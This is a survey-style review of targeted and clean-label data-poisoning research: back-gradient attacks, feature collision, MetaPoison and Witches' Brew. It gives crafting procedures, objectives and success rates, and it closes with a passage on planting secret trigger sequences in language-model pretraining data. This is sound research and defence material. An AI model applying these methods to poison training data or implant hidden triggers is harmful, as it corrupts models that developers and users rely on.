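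All these attacks hold the victim's settings fixed while the poisons change. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), argued that this overstates the harm. A victim who uses a small trusted dataset to choose the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) will choose a stronger penalty when the training data contains poisons, which dampens their effect. When the attack accounted for this response, regularization gave partial protection, contrary to earlier reports. The objection also applies to Biggio and colleagues, who kept the cap $C$ at 1 throughout. It does not apply when victims never retune their settings.

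### The test on a convolutional network

The last experiment in the 2017 paper was the closest to modern practice, and the attack mostly failed. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the back-gradient method on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, all of which the victim trained. Goldblum and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that the method had been applied only to a single-layer network. The network had to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images. The attacker added ten poisons, slightly under 1% of the training set, and went over them twice. The poisons raised the test error only a little, and not significantly. Under the same conditions, ten poisons raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

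The poisons also failed to transfer. Those made against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those made against the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips. The changes to the digits were easy to see in the logistic-regression poisons, but the poisons made against the network looked the same as the original digits. The paper suggests that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this.

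They take the result as a sign that deep networks "seem to be more resilient" to very small amounts of poison, at least in this simple case, and say the main limitation of their work is that they did not test deep networks thoroughly. Their conclusion still states that an attacker who controls a small fraction of the data can significantly compromise neural networks. The evidence for this comes from the network with ten hidden units and a budget of about 15%.

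The attack may have been too weak to test the network's resilience. It optimized the poisons separately, which Goldblum and colleagues attribute to the memory needed to differentiate through several training steps. It also rebuilt the weights only approximately, and errors in the weights affect a network's second derivatives at every step. The gradient may also have poorly predicted the effect of finite changes. Maclaurin and colleagues had trained a small network for only 50 steps and found that, at high learning rates, the gradient through training no longer reflects the overall shape of the loss.

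The goal was also demanding, because an indiscriminate attack has to shift predictions across the whole test set. Koh and Liang's ten altered images had to change only one prediction, in a model whose features were fixed. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack that also differentiates through training steps, succeeded against deep networks trained in full. But it optimized all its poisons together and aimed mainly at single test images, so its success does not show whether the resilience seen in 2017 came from the network, the goal or the method.

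## MetaPoison, 2020: unrolling two steps over many models

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) returned to the case where back-gradient poisoning had failed, a deep network in which the victim trains every layer. They made it harder by requiring the poisons to be clean-label and having the victim train from scratch, with random initial weights and a random image order, both unknown to the attacker.

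The goal was easier, though, because the attack was targeted: a single test image, the target, had to receive a chosen wrong label. If $X$ stands for the pixels of the poisons and $\phi$ for the attacker's loss on the target, the attacker wants to minimize the average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta_T(X))\big]$$

over all the starting weights and batch orders that the victim might draw. The back-gradient attack had minimized $\phi$ for one run.

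### Feature collision

Clean-label attacks on deep networks at the time mostly used feature collision, which does not differentiate through training at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed it. The attacker takes an ordinary image $b$ from one class, say a dog, and a target $t$ from another, say a fish. They then look for an image $x$ that minimizes

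$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $f$ gives the features that the network passes to its top layer. The first term moves the poison onto the target in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the dog. The victim trains on the poison with its correct label, "dog", and the boundary between the classes shifts to put it on the dog side. The fish lies next to it in feature space and ends up on the dog side too.

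Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task, training only the network's top layer. For each of 1,099 test images, adding one poison was enough for the attack to succeed, while Koh and Liang had succeeded on 57% by altering one training image. The top layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801), so training could fit every example, including the poison. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

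When the victim retrained all the layers, the boundary hardly moved. The lower layers changed instead, moving the poison back among the other images of its class and leaving the target where it was. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by blending a faint copy of the target into each poison, and reached success rates of up to 60% with about 50 such poisons. But their victim started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten epochs (passes through the training data) at a very low learning rate.

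Feature collision also depends on knowing the network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable on white-box models, where the attacker has the weights. If the victim trains from scratch, the features the attacker would need to match do not exist yet.

### Metagradients on graphs

Unrolling had already worked against deep models in another domain. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) used it to attack networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These networks use the features of a node's neighbors as well as the node's own, so an attacker can do damage by adding or removing links.

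Zügner and Günnemann took the method from meta-learning, where researchers differentiate through short training runs to find settings, such as starting weights, that make later training go well. They treated every possible link as a setting and looked for changes that would make later training go badly. They unrolled 100 steps of training on a simple surrogate model, which gave a metagradient entry for every pair of nodes. Because a link either exists or does not, they could not adjust it slightly along the gradient. Instead, they added or removed the one link with the largest predicted effect, retrained the surrogate from new random weights, and repeated this until they used up the poison budget.

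Changing 5% of the links raised the error of a standard graph network from 16.6% to 24.5% on one citation dataset, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on a network of political blogs. A version that needed less computation, which took the gradient after training but ignored how training responds to the links, raised the error on the citation dataset only to 17.2%. Another test by Zügner and Günnemann showed that the attack did its damage through training. Weights trained on the clean graph lost only a little accuracy when applied to a heavily poisoned graph, while weights trained on the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean graph.

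*Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) used this attack as an especially strong test of a defense. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to models that predict missing links. Its attack made a model predict a nonexistent link in 90–100% of attempts, compared with 60–70% for Zügner and Günnemann's method, though with only 20 attempts per setting.

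Huang and colleagues faced some difficulties that attacks on graphs avoid. The graph surrogate had a single weight matrix and trained on the whole graph at each step, so there was no batch order to guess. An image network trains for tens of thousands of steps on random batches.

### The crafting procedure

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In a typical attack, they chose a photograph of a bird from the test set as the target and altered 500 of the training photographs of dogs, 1% of the training set, so that the victim would classify the bird as a dog. The attacker's loss is negative when the network gives the target the label the attacker wants, and positive otherwise.

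1. Start 24 surrogate networks from different random weights and train each for a different number of epochs, so that together they cover the first two dozen epochs of training.
2. Copy each surrogate's weights and take two training steps on batches that mix poisons with clean images.
3. Measure the loss on the target after the two steps and average it over the 24 networks.
4. Differentiate this average back through both steps to the pixels of the poisons, update the pixels, and move any that exceed the limits back within them.
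5. Train each surrogate for one more ordinary epoch. If a surrogate has reached the end of its range, restart it from new random weights.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 sixty times. The surrogates are at different epochs, so the poisons have to push any network toward the wrong answer at any stage of training. The restarts prevent the poisons from adapting to 24 particular sets of starting weights.

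The gradient in step 4 is the unrolled formula from the first section, cut to two steps. For one surrogate that starts at $\theta_0$ and trains with learning rate $\alpha$, it is

$$\nabla_X\,\phi(\theta_2) = -\alpha\left[M_1^{\top} g + M_0^{\top}(I - \alpha H_1)\,g\right], \qquad g = \nabla\phi(\theta_2).$$

Here $M_t$ is the mixed second derivative at $\theta_t$ and $H_1$ is the Hessian at $\theta_1$. The $M_1$ term comes from the second step and the $M_0$ term from the first. Following this gradient turns the poisons' training gradient toward the gradient of the attacker's loss. The Witches' Brew attack later optimized this alignment directly.

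The attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8 of its 256 levels. They may also remap the image's colors, moving any color by at most 0.04, which is a tighter cap than usual for color remapping. Unlike Koh and Liang's smaller changes, a shift of several levels survives rounding, so an attacker could save these poisons as ordinary image files.

Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, and compare this with the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues reported for feature collision. The 5,760 is the product of two unrolled steps, a factor of two for the backward pass through them, 60 rounds of crafting, and 24 surrogates. Crafting 500 poisons took about 6 GPU-hours, or 5 if the attacker had already trained and saved the surrogates.

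The comparison understates how much computation MetaPoison needs. It leaves out training the surrogate networks, which adds an epoch per network in every round. Each unrolled step also processes the clean images in its batch, about 99 for every poison at a 1% budget, while feature collision needs no clean training images. The total is still small for an attacker with one GPU, but it is far more than altering an input to a trained model requires.

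### The case for a short unroll

Huang and colleagues unrolled only two steps partly because it was infeasible to differentiate through the victim's whole training run, which takes 80,000 steps for 200 epochs on batches of 125 images. They also argue that a short unroll gives better poisons than a long one, citing truncation, numerical error and overfitting.

The truncation argument relies on a theorem by Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. They proved that when a gradient keeps only the contributions of the last $K$ training steps, its error can shrink exponentially as $K$ grows. The proof requires the training loss to curve upward in every direction around the final weights, so that early changes fade before training ends.

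The share of the derivative that two steps capture depends on the curvature. Along a direction of curvature $\lambda$, with learning rate $\eta$, the last $K$ steps account for a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^K$ of the derivative at convergence. In the one-weight model of the first section, $\eta\lambda$ was 0.5, so two steps capture 75%. When $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, they capture 2%. Along flat directions every step counts equally. Shaban and colleagues saw the same limitation in a neural network that had to recognize characters from one example each. The error of the truncated gradient shrank exponentially only when they regularized the network's training.

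The theorem also describes a different calculation from the one in MetaPoison. Shaban and colleagues finish a training run and then differentiate back through its last steps, while Huang and colleagues start from a partly trained network, take two steps and measure the loss there. In the character experiment, Shaban and colleagues also tried training for only one step, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues do. Accuracy was 96.6%, slightly below the 97.7% they got by training for 50 steps and differentiating through the last one.

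MetaPoison therefore optimizes the poisons' effect two training steps ahead, rather than their effect on the finished network, on the assumption that many small effects will add up. In the crafting curves of Huang and colleagues, the average loss on the target two steps ahead fell from about 9 to about 4 over the first 25 rounds, then leveled off. It never went below zero, so two steps of training on the poisons did not, on average, make a surrogate misclassify the target. Victims who trained on the same poisons for 200 epochs did misclassify it. The poisons also kept improving for up to 200 rounds, long after the crafting loss had leveled off. An attacker therefore has to train victims to test the poisons, because the crafting loss doesn't show how well they work. For the same reason, the attack's success is weak evidence of how accurately anyone can compute the effect of data on a finished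 model.

Huang and colleagues support their point about numerical error by citing Maclaurin and colleagues, whose rounding errors grew with each step backward through training. That argument is weaker than it seems, because an attacker can avoid those errors by storing the weights. A long unroll can still overflow, however, where the loss curves downward.

Overfitting is the most convincing of the three concerns. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate overfit to that network's weights at that epoch and failed on newly initialized networks. On this view, an exact gradient for one run would make the problem worse, while a short unroll acts as a regularizer. They cite *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), in which Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues noted that limiting the number of inner steps is a kind of early stopping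 and can itself be useful. Franceschi and colleagues also proved that, when the inner problem has a unique solution, the solutions of the shortened problem approach those of the full one as the number of steps grows.

Later theory supports the general concern about overfitting. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, derived bounds that help explain why gradient-based bilevel methods overfit their validation set, and proved that regularization at both levels reduces this overfitting. *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports that too many inner or outer steps can raise the test error, and that too few lead to underfitting. Both papers study overfitting to a sample of data, so their results do not directly cover the related problem of an attacker's poisons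 overfitting to a sample of networks.

### What the ablations support

Huang and colleagues varied the parts of the procedure separately.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the attack |
|--|--|
| 1 surrogate instead of 24 | Ineffective |
| More than 24 surrogates | Little further gain |
| No restarts from new weights | 51% success, against 60% with restarts |
| 1 unrolled step instead of 2 | Clearly worse |
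| 3 to 9 unrolled steps | About the same |
| 12 unrolled steps | Slightly better |
| 200 rounds of crafting instead of 60 | Better |
| Pixel limit of 2 and color limit of 0.02 | Still succeeds in a notable share of runs |

Using many surrogate models matters most. The evidence that restarts help is weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest when they call the effect significant. The rates with and without restarts come from 100 victim runs. If that means 100 runs for each, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be due to chance.

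The test of unroll length supports using two steps to save compute, but it does not show that longer unrolls do harm. Success did not fall as the number of steps increased, and the longest unroll, twelve steps, did slightly better than the rest. Twelve steps are only 3% of an epoch, so the test does not show what a gradient through a whole run would achieve. Engstrom and colleagues computed such gradients in 2025.

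In Zügner and Günnemann's attacks on graphs, whether a short unroll did more damage than a long one seems to have depended on the data and the model. They repeated the attack with surrogates trained for 10 steps instead of 100. On one citation dataset, the shorter run raised the standard graph network's error to 29.7%, compared with 24.5% for the longer run. On the other citation dataset, the shorter run did less damage (29.9% compared with 34.6%), and on the political blogs it did less against all three kinds of victim.

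### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Huang and colleagues first repeated an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues in which the victim fine-tunes a network already trained on clean data, and the attacker knows the pretrained weights. MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poisons among the 50,000 training images (0.05%). Feature collision succeeded much less often, even when a much larger share of the images was poisoned. It also failed unless each poison contained a faint copy of the target, which MetaPoison does not need.

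The poisons also worked differently. In the features fed to the top layer, they did not overlap with the target or even lie among the images of its class. Instead, training on them moved the target across the boundary. A defender who looks for dogs with birdlike features in the top layer might therefore miss them.

To test the attack on victims trained from scratch, Huang and colleagues crafted poisons against ten target images for each pair of classes and trained six victims on each set of poisons, for 60 results per setting. They counted an attack as successful only if the victim gave the target the chosen wrong label. One pair used dog images as poisons against bird targets, and the other used frog images against airplane targets. With a 1% budget, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the two pairs and three architectures. On the dog–bird pair, the attack succeeded in 72% of runs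 against ResNet20, a standard 20-layer image network. Feature collision failed at every budget.

Success dropped most between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but some attacks worked even at 0.01%, or five images. Altering a single dog image occasionally changed a ResNet20's answer. The poisons all come from one class, so a 1% budget alters a tenth of the dog images and a 10% budget alters all of them. The poisons noticeably lowered the victim's accuracy on ordinary images only at the 10% budget.

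For the smaller budgets in these experiments, Huang and colleagues used subsets of 5,000 poisons they had crafted together. A subset of 500 did better than 500 poisons crafted as a complete set. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more adjustable pixels makes the optimization easier. That a subset works by itself is useful to an attacker who puts images on the web and can't be sure the victim will collect them all. But the figure of 6 GPU-hours is for crafting 500 poisons, not the larger set that the main results rely on.

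Huang and colleagues also tracked the attack during training, using 72 ResNet20 networks at each of three poison budgets (0%, 0.5% and 5%), all with the same target bird. The training and validation accuracy curves were indistinguishable across budgets. The loss on the target separated early, leveling off at about 12 without poisons, near 0 at a 0.5% budget and at about −6 at 5%. A victim who does not know which image is the target cannot plot the target loss and would see nothing unusual.

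During training, the target moved gradually in the network's feature space from its own class to the poisons' class, while the poisons lay on the side of their class nearest the birds. Huang and colleagues suggest that the poisons share so many features with the target that the network can no longer separate the two. They inferred this from a two-dimensional projection and did not test it by intervening on the features.

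### Other architectures and a commercial service

An attacker may also be wrong about the victim's architecture and settings. Huang and colleagues crafted poisons on a six-layer convolutional network with one set of training options and tested them on victims trained with others. Large changes in learning rate or batch size reduced success somewhat. Data augmentation, in which the victim randomly crops and mirrors the training images, also caused only a modest loss, though they had expected that it might cancel the effect of such small pixel changes.

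Poisons also transferred between architectures, though not equally well in both directions. Those crafted on ResNet20 succeeded in more than 70% of runs against the other two networks. Poisons crafted on VGG13 did much worse against ResNet20 than ResNet20's did against VGG13. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which rescales each layer's inputs and may regularize the crafting. An attacker can choose the surrogate whose poisons transfer best.

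The back-gradient poisons of 2017 did not transfer at all between logistic regression and a convolutional network. Averaging over many networks may partly explain why MetaPoison's poisons transfer better, since poisons that work on 24 different networks are more likely to work on another.

MetaPoison then tested poisons crafted on ResNet20 against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains an image classifier on a customer's data without revealing the architecture or training method. The service trained 20 models on poisoned CIFAR-10, two for each of ten target birds. At a 0.5% budget, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, with little effect on accuracy. With 20 models, 15% is three successes, so the figure is imprecise. The result still shows that the attack can work against a system whose training the attacker can't see.

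The attacker could not see how the service trained its model, but in all these experiments it had the victim's entire clean dataset and trained the surrogates on it. Someone who poisons images on the web would have to guess what else the victim will collect, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the attack's success depends on guessing correctly.

### Other goals and other targets

Feature collision can only pull a target into the poisons' class. MetaPoison lets the attacker choose any loss, and Huang and colleagues used this to try two new schemes.

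The first, self-concealment, uses poisons from the target's own class to push the target out of it. The paper's example is a person who submits altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system so that it will not recognize them later. With a 10% budget, victim models misclassified the target bird in every run and the target airplane in 95% of runs. However, that budget covers every training image of the class, as if the person had supplied all the photographs of themselves used to train the system.

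The other scheme spreads the poisons over all ten classes. A single class may contain too few images to poison, since in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes each makes up only 0.1% of the images. Huang and colleagues altered 1% of the dataset in each class, 10% in total, to make victim models give a bird a label of their choice. On average, 40–50% of victims gave that label.

The method was much weaker as an indiscriminate attack. When Huang and colleagues replaced the loss on one target with the average loss on random held-out images, the poisons raised the victim's error by only a few percentage points, at budgets of 1% and 5%. Attacks on five targets at once still had double-digit success rates. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of constraints, since the same poisons have to work on every image in the held-out set. This suggests that much of the resilience a convolutional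 network seemed to have in 2017 came from the attack's indiscriminate goal.

Some targets are much easier to attack than others. Huang and colleagues tested all 100 pairs of poison and target class and found that poisoning could work for every pair. To save time, they ran these tests on a tenth of CIFAR-10, with a 10% budget. Trucks were the hardest targets and the weakest poisons, and frogs were the easiest targets. When they attacked 20 different airplanes with poisoned frogs, success varied widely between airplanes. They concluded that the particular image matters more than the pair of classes. The main results average over ten targets per pair, so a success rate such as 72% may combine images that almost every victim gets wrong with others that the attack seldom affects.

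## Witches' Brew, 2020: matching gradients instead of unrolling

Most of MetaPoison's computation goes into training surrogate networks, processing clean images and differentiating through two training steps. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) removed nearly all of this computation. Like MetaPoison, it is a targeted clean-label attack on a victim that trains from scratch. Huang and Geiping worked on both attacks.

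### The matching objective

An attacker who could add anything to the training set would add the target image with the wrong label, and the model would learn that label. A clean-label attacker can't do this. But an image affects training only through the gradient it contributes at each step, so correctly labeled images that produce a similar gradient should have a similar effect.

The attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, batch order or random augmentation. They pick $P$ training images that already have the label they want the target to receive. In one example, the target is an otter that should come out as a Labrador retriever, so the poisons are photographs of Labradors. The attacker then takes one network trained on clean data, holds its weights $\theta$ fixed, and computes two gradients with respect to those weights. One is $\nabla\phi(\theta)$, the gradient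 of the attacker's loss on the target. The other is the sum of the poisons' training gradients,

$$G(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss on one image, $y_i$ its correct label, $\delta_i$ the change to its pixels, and $X$ stands for all the poisoned pixels together. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimize

$$\mathcal{B}(X) = 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla\phi(\theta),\, G(X)\rangle}{\|\nabla\phi(\theta)\|\;\|G(X)\|}.$$

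The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

The objective ignores the gradients' lengths because they change a great deal during training, and no fixed set of images could match them throughout. The target's and poisons' gradients also differ in length at any one point in training. In logistic regression, the gradient contains the factor $1-\sigma$, which is larger for examples the model fits badly. If a trained model gives the target's wrong label a probability of 1% and the poisons' correct labels 99%, this factor is about 100 times larger for the target. When Geiping and colleagues matched length as well as direction, the attack's success rate on an 18-layer ResNet fell from 91% to 61%. Matching both worked better only on networks much narrower than usual.

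Gradient matching is closely related to unrolling a single step. If a surrogate takes one training step of size $\alpha$ from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, the metagradient of the attacker's loss $\phi$ is $-\alpha M^{\top}\nabla\phi(\theta_1)$, where $M$ is the mixed second derivative. Descending this metagradient moves the pixels along $M^{\top}\nabla\phi(\theta_1)$, while maximizing the inner product of $\nabla\phi(\theta_0)$ and $G(X)$ moves them along $M^{\top}\nabla\phi(\theta_0)$. The two directions differ only in whether the attacker evaluates $\nabla\phi$ before or after the step. Cosine similarity also corrects for the gradients' lengths. Gradient matching doesn't require taking the step, so the attacker doesn't have to process the clean images that would be part of it.

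### Why ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss

Suppose the victim takes one step with learning rate $\eta$. Split the training gradient into a part $g_c$ from the clean images and a part $g_p$ from the poisons. To first order,

$$\phi\big(\theta - \eta(g_c + g_p)\big) \approx \phi(\theta) - \eta\,\langle\nabla\phi(\theta),\, g_c\rangle - \eta\,\langle\nabla\phi(\theta),\, g_p\rangle.$$

The last term lowers the attacker's loss whenever the poisons' gradient is within 90 degrees of the attacker's gradient. The clean images can raise that loss, because they include other images of the target's class, which train the network to give the target its true label. When they do, the loss falls only if the poisons lower it by more than the clean images raise it.

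The expansion ignores curvature, so it can fail for long steps. Write $g$ for the whole training gradient, $\gamma$ for its angle with $\nabla\phi$, and $\Lambda$ for a bound on how fast $\nabla\phi$ changes with the weights. The attacker's loss is then certain to fall if

$$\frac{\eta\Lambda}{2} < \frac{\|\nabla\phi\|}{\|g\|}\,\cos\gamma .$$

Geiping and colleagues prove a slightly stricter version of this. Their printed proposition inverts the ratio of lengths in the condition, but the proof uses the correct ratio. They also show that if $\cos\gamma$ stays above some positive constant from some step onward, $\nabla\phi$ shrinks to zero, so training settles at a stationary point of the attacker's loss, though the loss there need not be low. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while real victims train on random batches with momentum.

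The strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned for the rest of training. The attacker enforces alignment only at the surrogate's weights, while the victim starts from different weights and may never come near them. Geiping and colleagues argue that alignment carries over because, in the extreme case with no limit on pixel changes, a poison could be identical to the target and its gradient would match at every set of weights. The actual attack is far from that case, since it may change each pixel by only 8 or 16 of its 256 levels.

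Witches' Brew provides better evidence by tracking the average cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the victim's batch gradients in each epoch. Early in training, the similarity was positive with or without poisons. Later it became negative in the network trained on clean data, as ordinary training moved the target away from the wrong label, but stayed positive in the poisoned one.

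The alignment seems to come from a small share of the poisons. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) searched for the smallest subset of poisons that made an attack succeed. For victims trained from scratch, this subset contained only 8% of the poisons, and the attack failed without them. According to the paper, this is because few randomly chosen images can match a gradient with so many dimensions under a tight pixel limit.

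An attacker who can watch the victim train doesn't need the assumption. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studied an attacker who sees the weights at every training step and makes new poisons for each. With as little as 1% poisoned data, this attacker could reduce an image classifier to chance accuracy, an indiscriminate goal that earlier poisoning attacks on neural networks had not reached. Someone who leaves altered images on the web can't see the weights during training, so they have to craft the poisons once.

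### Restarts, augmentation and ensembles

Geiping and colleagues used three techniques to make the poisons work on training runs the attacker can't see. The simplest, restarts, was to run the optimization eight times from different random pixel changes and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

Differentiable augmentation had the largest effect. Victims usually augment their training images, which can spoil the poisons' carefully adjusted pixels. Geiping and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of random transformations to the poisons at every crafting step and differentiated through them. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and pixel changes limited to 16 levels, poisons crafted without these transformations succeeded every time against victims who did not augment their data, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who did. Adding the transformations raised the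 latter rate to 91%.

An attacker can also match gradients on an ensemble of surrogates. With eight surrogates and no differentiable augmentation, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. Geiping and colleagues concluded that augmentation could replace a large ensemble, so the attacker would not have to train as many surrogates. They used a single surrogate for most of their experiments.

That surrogate must be trained, though not always fully. With a limit of 16 levels, 20 epochs were enough, but with a limit of 8 levels, success kept rising with further training.

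### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For each CIFAR-10 result, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and poison class and trained eight new victims on each set of poisons. They compared gradient matching with feature collision and with Bullseye Polytope, a later attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. They ran all three in the same crafting framework, but ran MetaPoison with its original code.

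| Attack, at a 1% budget | Six-layer network, limit 32 | ResNet-18, limit 16 |
|--|--|--|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

The comparison probably understates MetaPoison's performance. Huang and colleagues had tuned it for a limit of 8 levels plus a small color change. It did worse at 32 levels than at 16, so the first column gives its result at 16.

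Attacking one target lowered the victims' accuracy on other images by about 0.1 percentage points. Attacking several targets was harder because the same poisons had to match several gradients. With the budget fixed at 1%, success per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 16 targets and a 4% budget, it was 18%.

The main advance was that the attack worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues used a public pretrained network as the surrogate, so they did not have to train an ImageNet classifier to craft the poisons. At a budget of 0.05% and a limit of 8 levels, the attack succeeded in eight of ten cases, each tested on one newly trained ResNet-18.

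Each class makes up only about 0.1% of ImageNet. With a 0.1% budget, an attacker who wants the model to classify an otter as a Labrador has to alter nearly every Labrador in the training set, and with 0.05%, about half of them.

The attack could still work when the attacker didn't know exactly which images the victim would train on, a case Huang and colleagues had not tested for MetaPoison. When the victim trained on a random half of the poisoned ImageNet, all five attempts succeeded, and with a random 30%, three of five did. When the surrogate was also trained on a random subset, four of five and three of five succeeded, respectively. The victim's images still came from the dataset that the attacker had.

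Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, the commercial service that MetaPoison had attacked with CIFAR-10. They tested one target, poisoning 0.1% of the images and using a looser limit of 32 levels on pixel changes. The wrong label the attack aimed for was the model's top prediction for the target in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in every run.

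### What the shortcut saved

Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. The estimate includes training the surrogates, which Huang and colleagues' own count left out. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they estimate this would take more than 500 GPU-days. Witches' Brew took under four GPU-hours, about 3,000 times less. They note that caching and parallel computing could reduce the MetaPoison figure.

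The attack makes 2,000 passes over the poisons, 250 for each of eight restarts. When 0.1% of the dataset is poisoned, it processes as many images as two epochs of training, although each pass also differentiates the gradient with respect to the pixels. The amount of computation depends on the number of poisons, not the size of the dataset, so the attack scales to ImageNet.

For targeted attacks, matching gradients at one point took less compute than unrolling two training steps, and it worked on a dataset more than 20 times the size of CIFAR-10. But Geiping and colleagues changed several things at once. Using one surrogate instead of 24 accounts for a large part of the saving, and differentiable augmentation would presumably help an unrolled attack too. They did not test an unrolled attack with a single surrogate and augmentation, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy, if any,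 the attacker lost by not unrolling.

### How much the evaluation setting matters

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that published success rates for poisoning depend heavily on how researchers run the test. They re-created the original experiments for four older attacks, with success rates from 69% to 92% (the highest was for feature collision), then changed one element at a time.

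| Change to the feature-collision experiment | Success |
|--|--|
| None | 92% |
| Victim trains with standard augmentation and stochastic gradient descent | 51% |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 | 4% |
| Attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels | 7% |
| Target photograph mirrored after crafting | 7% |

The mirrored photograph matters for attacks on physical objects because an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify their car can't know exactly which picture the camera will take.

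Comparing two attacks at the same percentage poison budget means little if their training sets differ in size. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% of the training set while increasing the set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of convex polytope, another feature-space attack, fell from 100% to 26%, while that of a clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%.

A later benchmark compared attacks under fixed rules, with 100 random choices of target and poison images, pixel changes of at most 8 levels, and standard training. For victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the architecture used for crafting, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The other five attacks averaged under 3%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, gradient matching reached 32% and Bullseye Polytope 44%, but the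 gap could be chance because there were only 25 trials. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison.

Geiping and colleagues ran the same CIFAR-10 benchmark and got success rates of 45%, 36% and 8% with one surrogate. Using six surrogates, two of each architecture, they raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%, so an ensemble still helps when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, retested gradient matching on victims trained for 160 epochs. They found lower success rates than the original paper and attribute the difference to its victims having trained for only 40 epochs. All results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 1% budget.

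| Tested by | Epochs of victim training | Pixel limit | Success |
|--|--|--|--|
| Geiping and colleagues | 40 | 16 | 90% |
| He and colleagues | 160 | 16 | 73% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 200 | 8 | 45% |
| He and colleagues | 160 | 8 | 35% |
| He and colleagues | 160 | 4 | 10% |

The pixel limit has the clearest effect, and it also changes the comparison with MetaPoison, which He and colleagues ran under the same conditions. At 16 levels, gradient matching reached 73% against MetaPoison's 43%. At 8 levels, the limit MetaPoison was designed for, the gap shrank to 35% against 28%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gradient matching kept a lead of about 19 points at 8 levels. Gradient matching still won every comparison at a 1% budget, but its large margin in the original experiments came partly from the looser limit.

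When pixel values could change by up to 16 levels, success ranged from 58% when the victim trained on blended pairs of images to 82% when it masked out random patches. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded 69% of the time on MobileNetV2, 43% on VGG11 and 36% on a pretrained vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.

He et al. proposed a change to address the weakness of using a single set of weights. Before matching gradients, they move the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the attacker's loss, and compute the attacker's gradient there. The poisons then have to work on a nearby network that is harder to attack. Success rose from 73% to 80% with pixel changes of up to 16 levels, and from 35% to 48% with changes of up to 8. The method needs less computation than an ensemble.

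### Secret sequences in a language model

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) applied gradient matching to the pretraining of language models. They wanted to protect data by letting the owner of a text dataset plant poisons in it and later test whether someone's model trained on it. They acknowledge that the same technique could also plant harmful behavior.

The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. Because a developer could block the model from repeating its training text, Bouaziz and colleagues kept the secret sequence out of the training data and looked for other token sequences whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient for producing the secret response after the secret prompt. The secret prompt and response correspond to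 the mislabeled target, and the crafted text corresponds to the altered Labradors.

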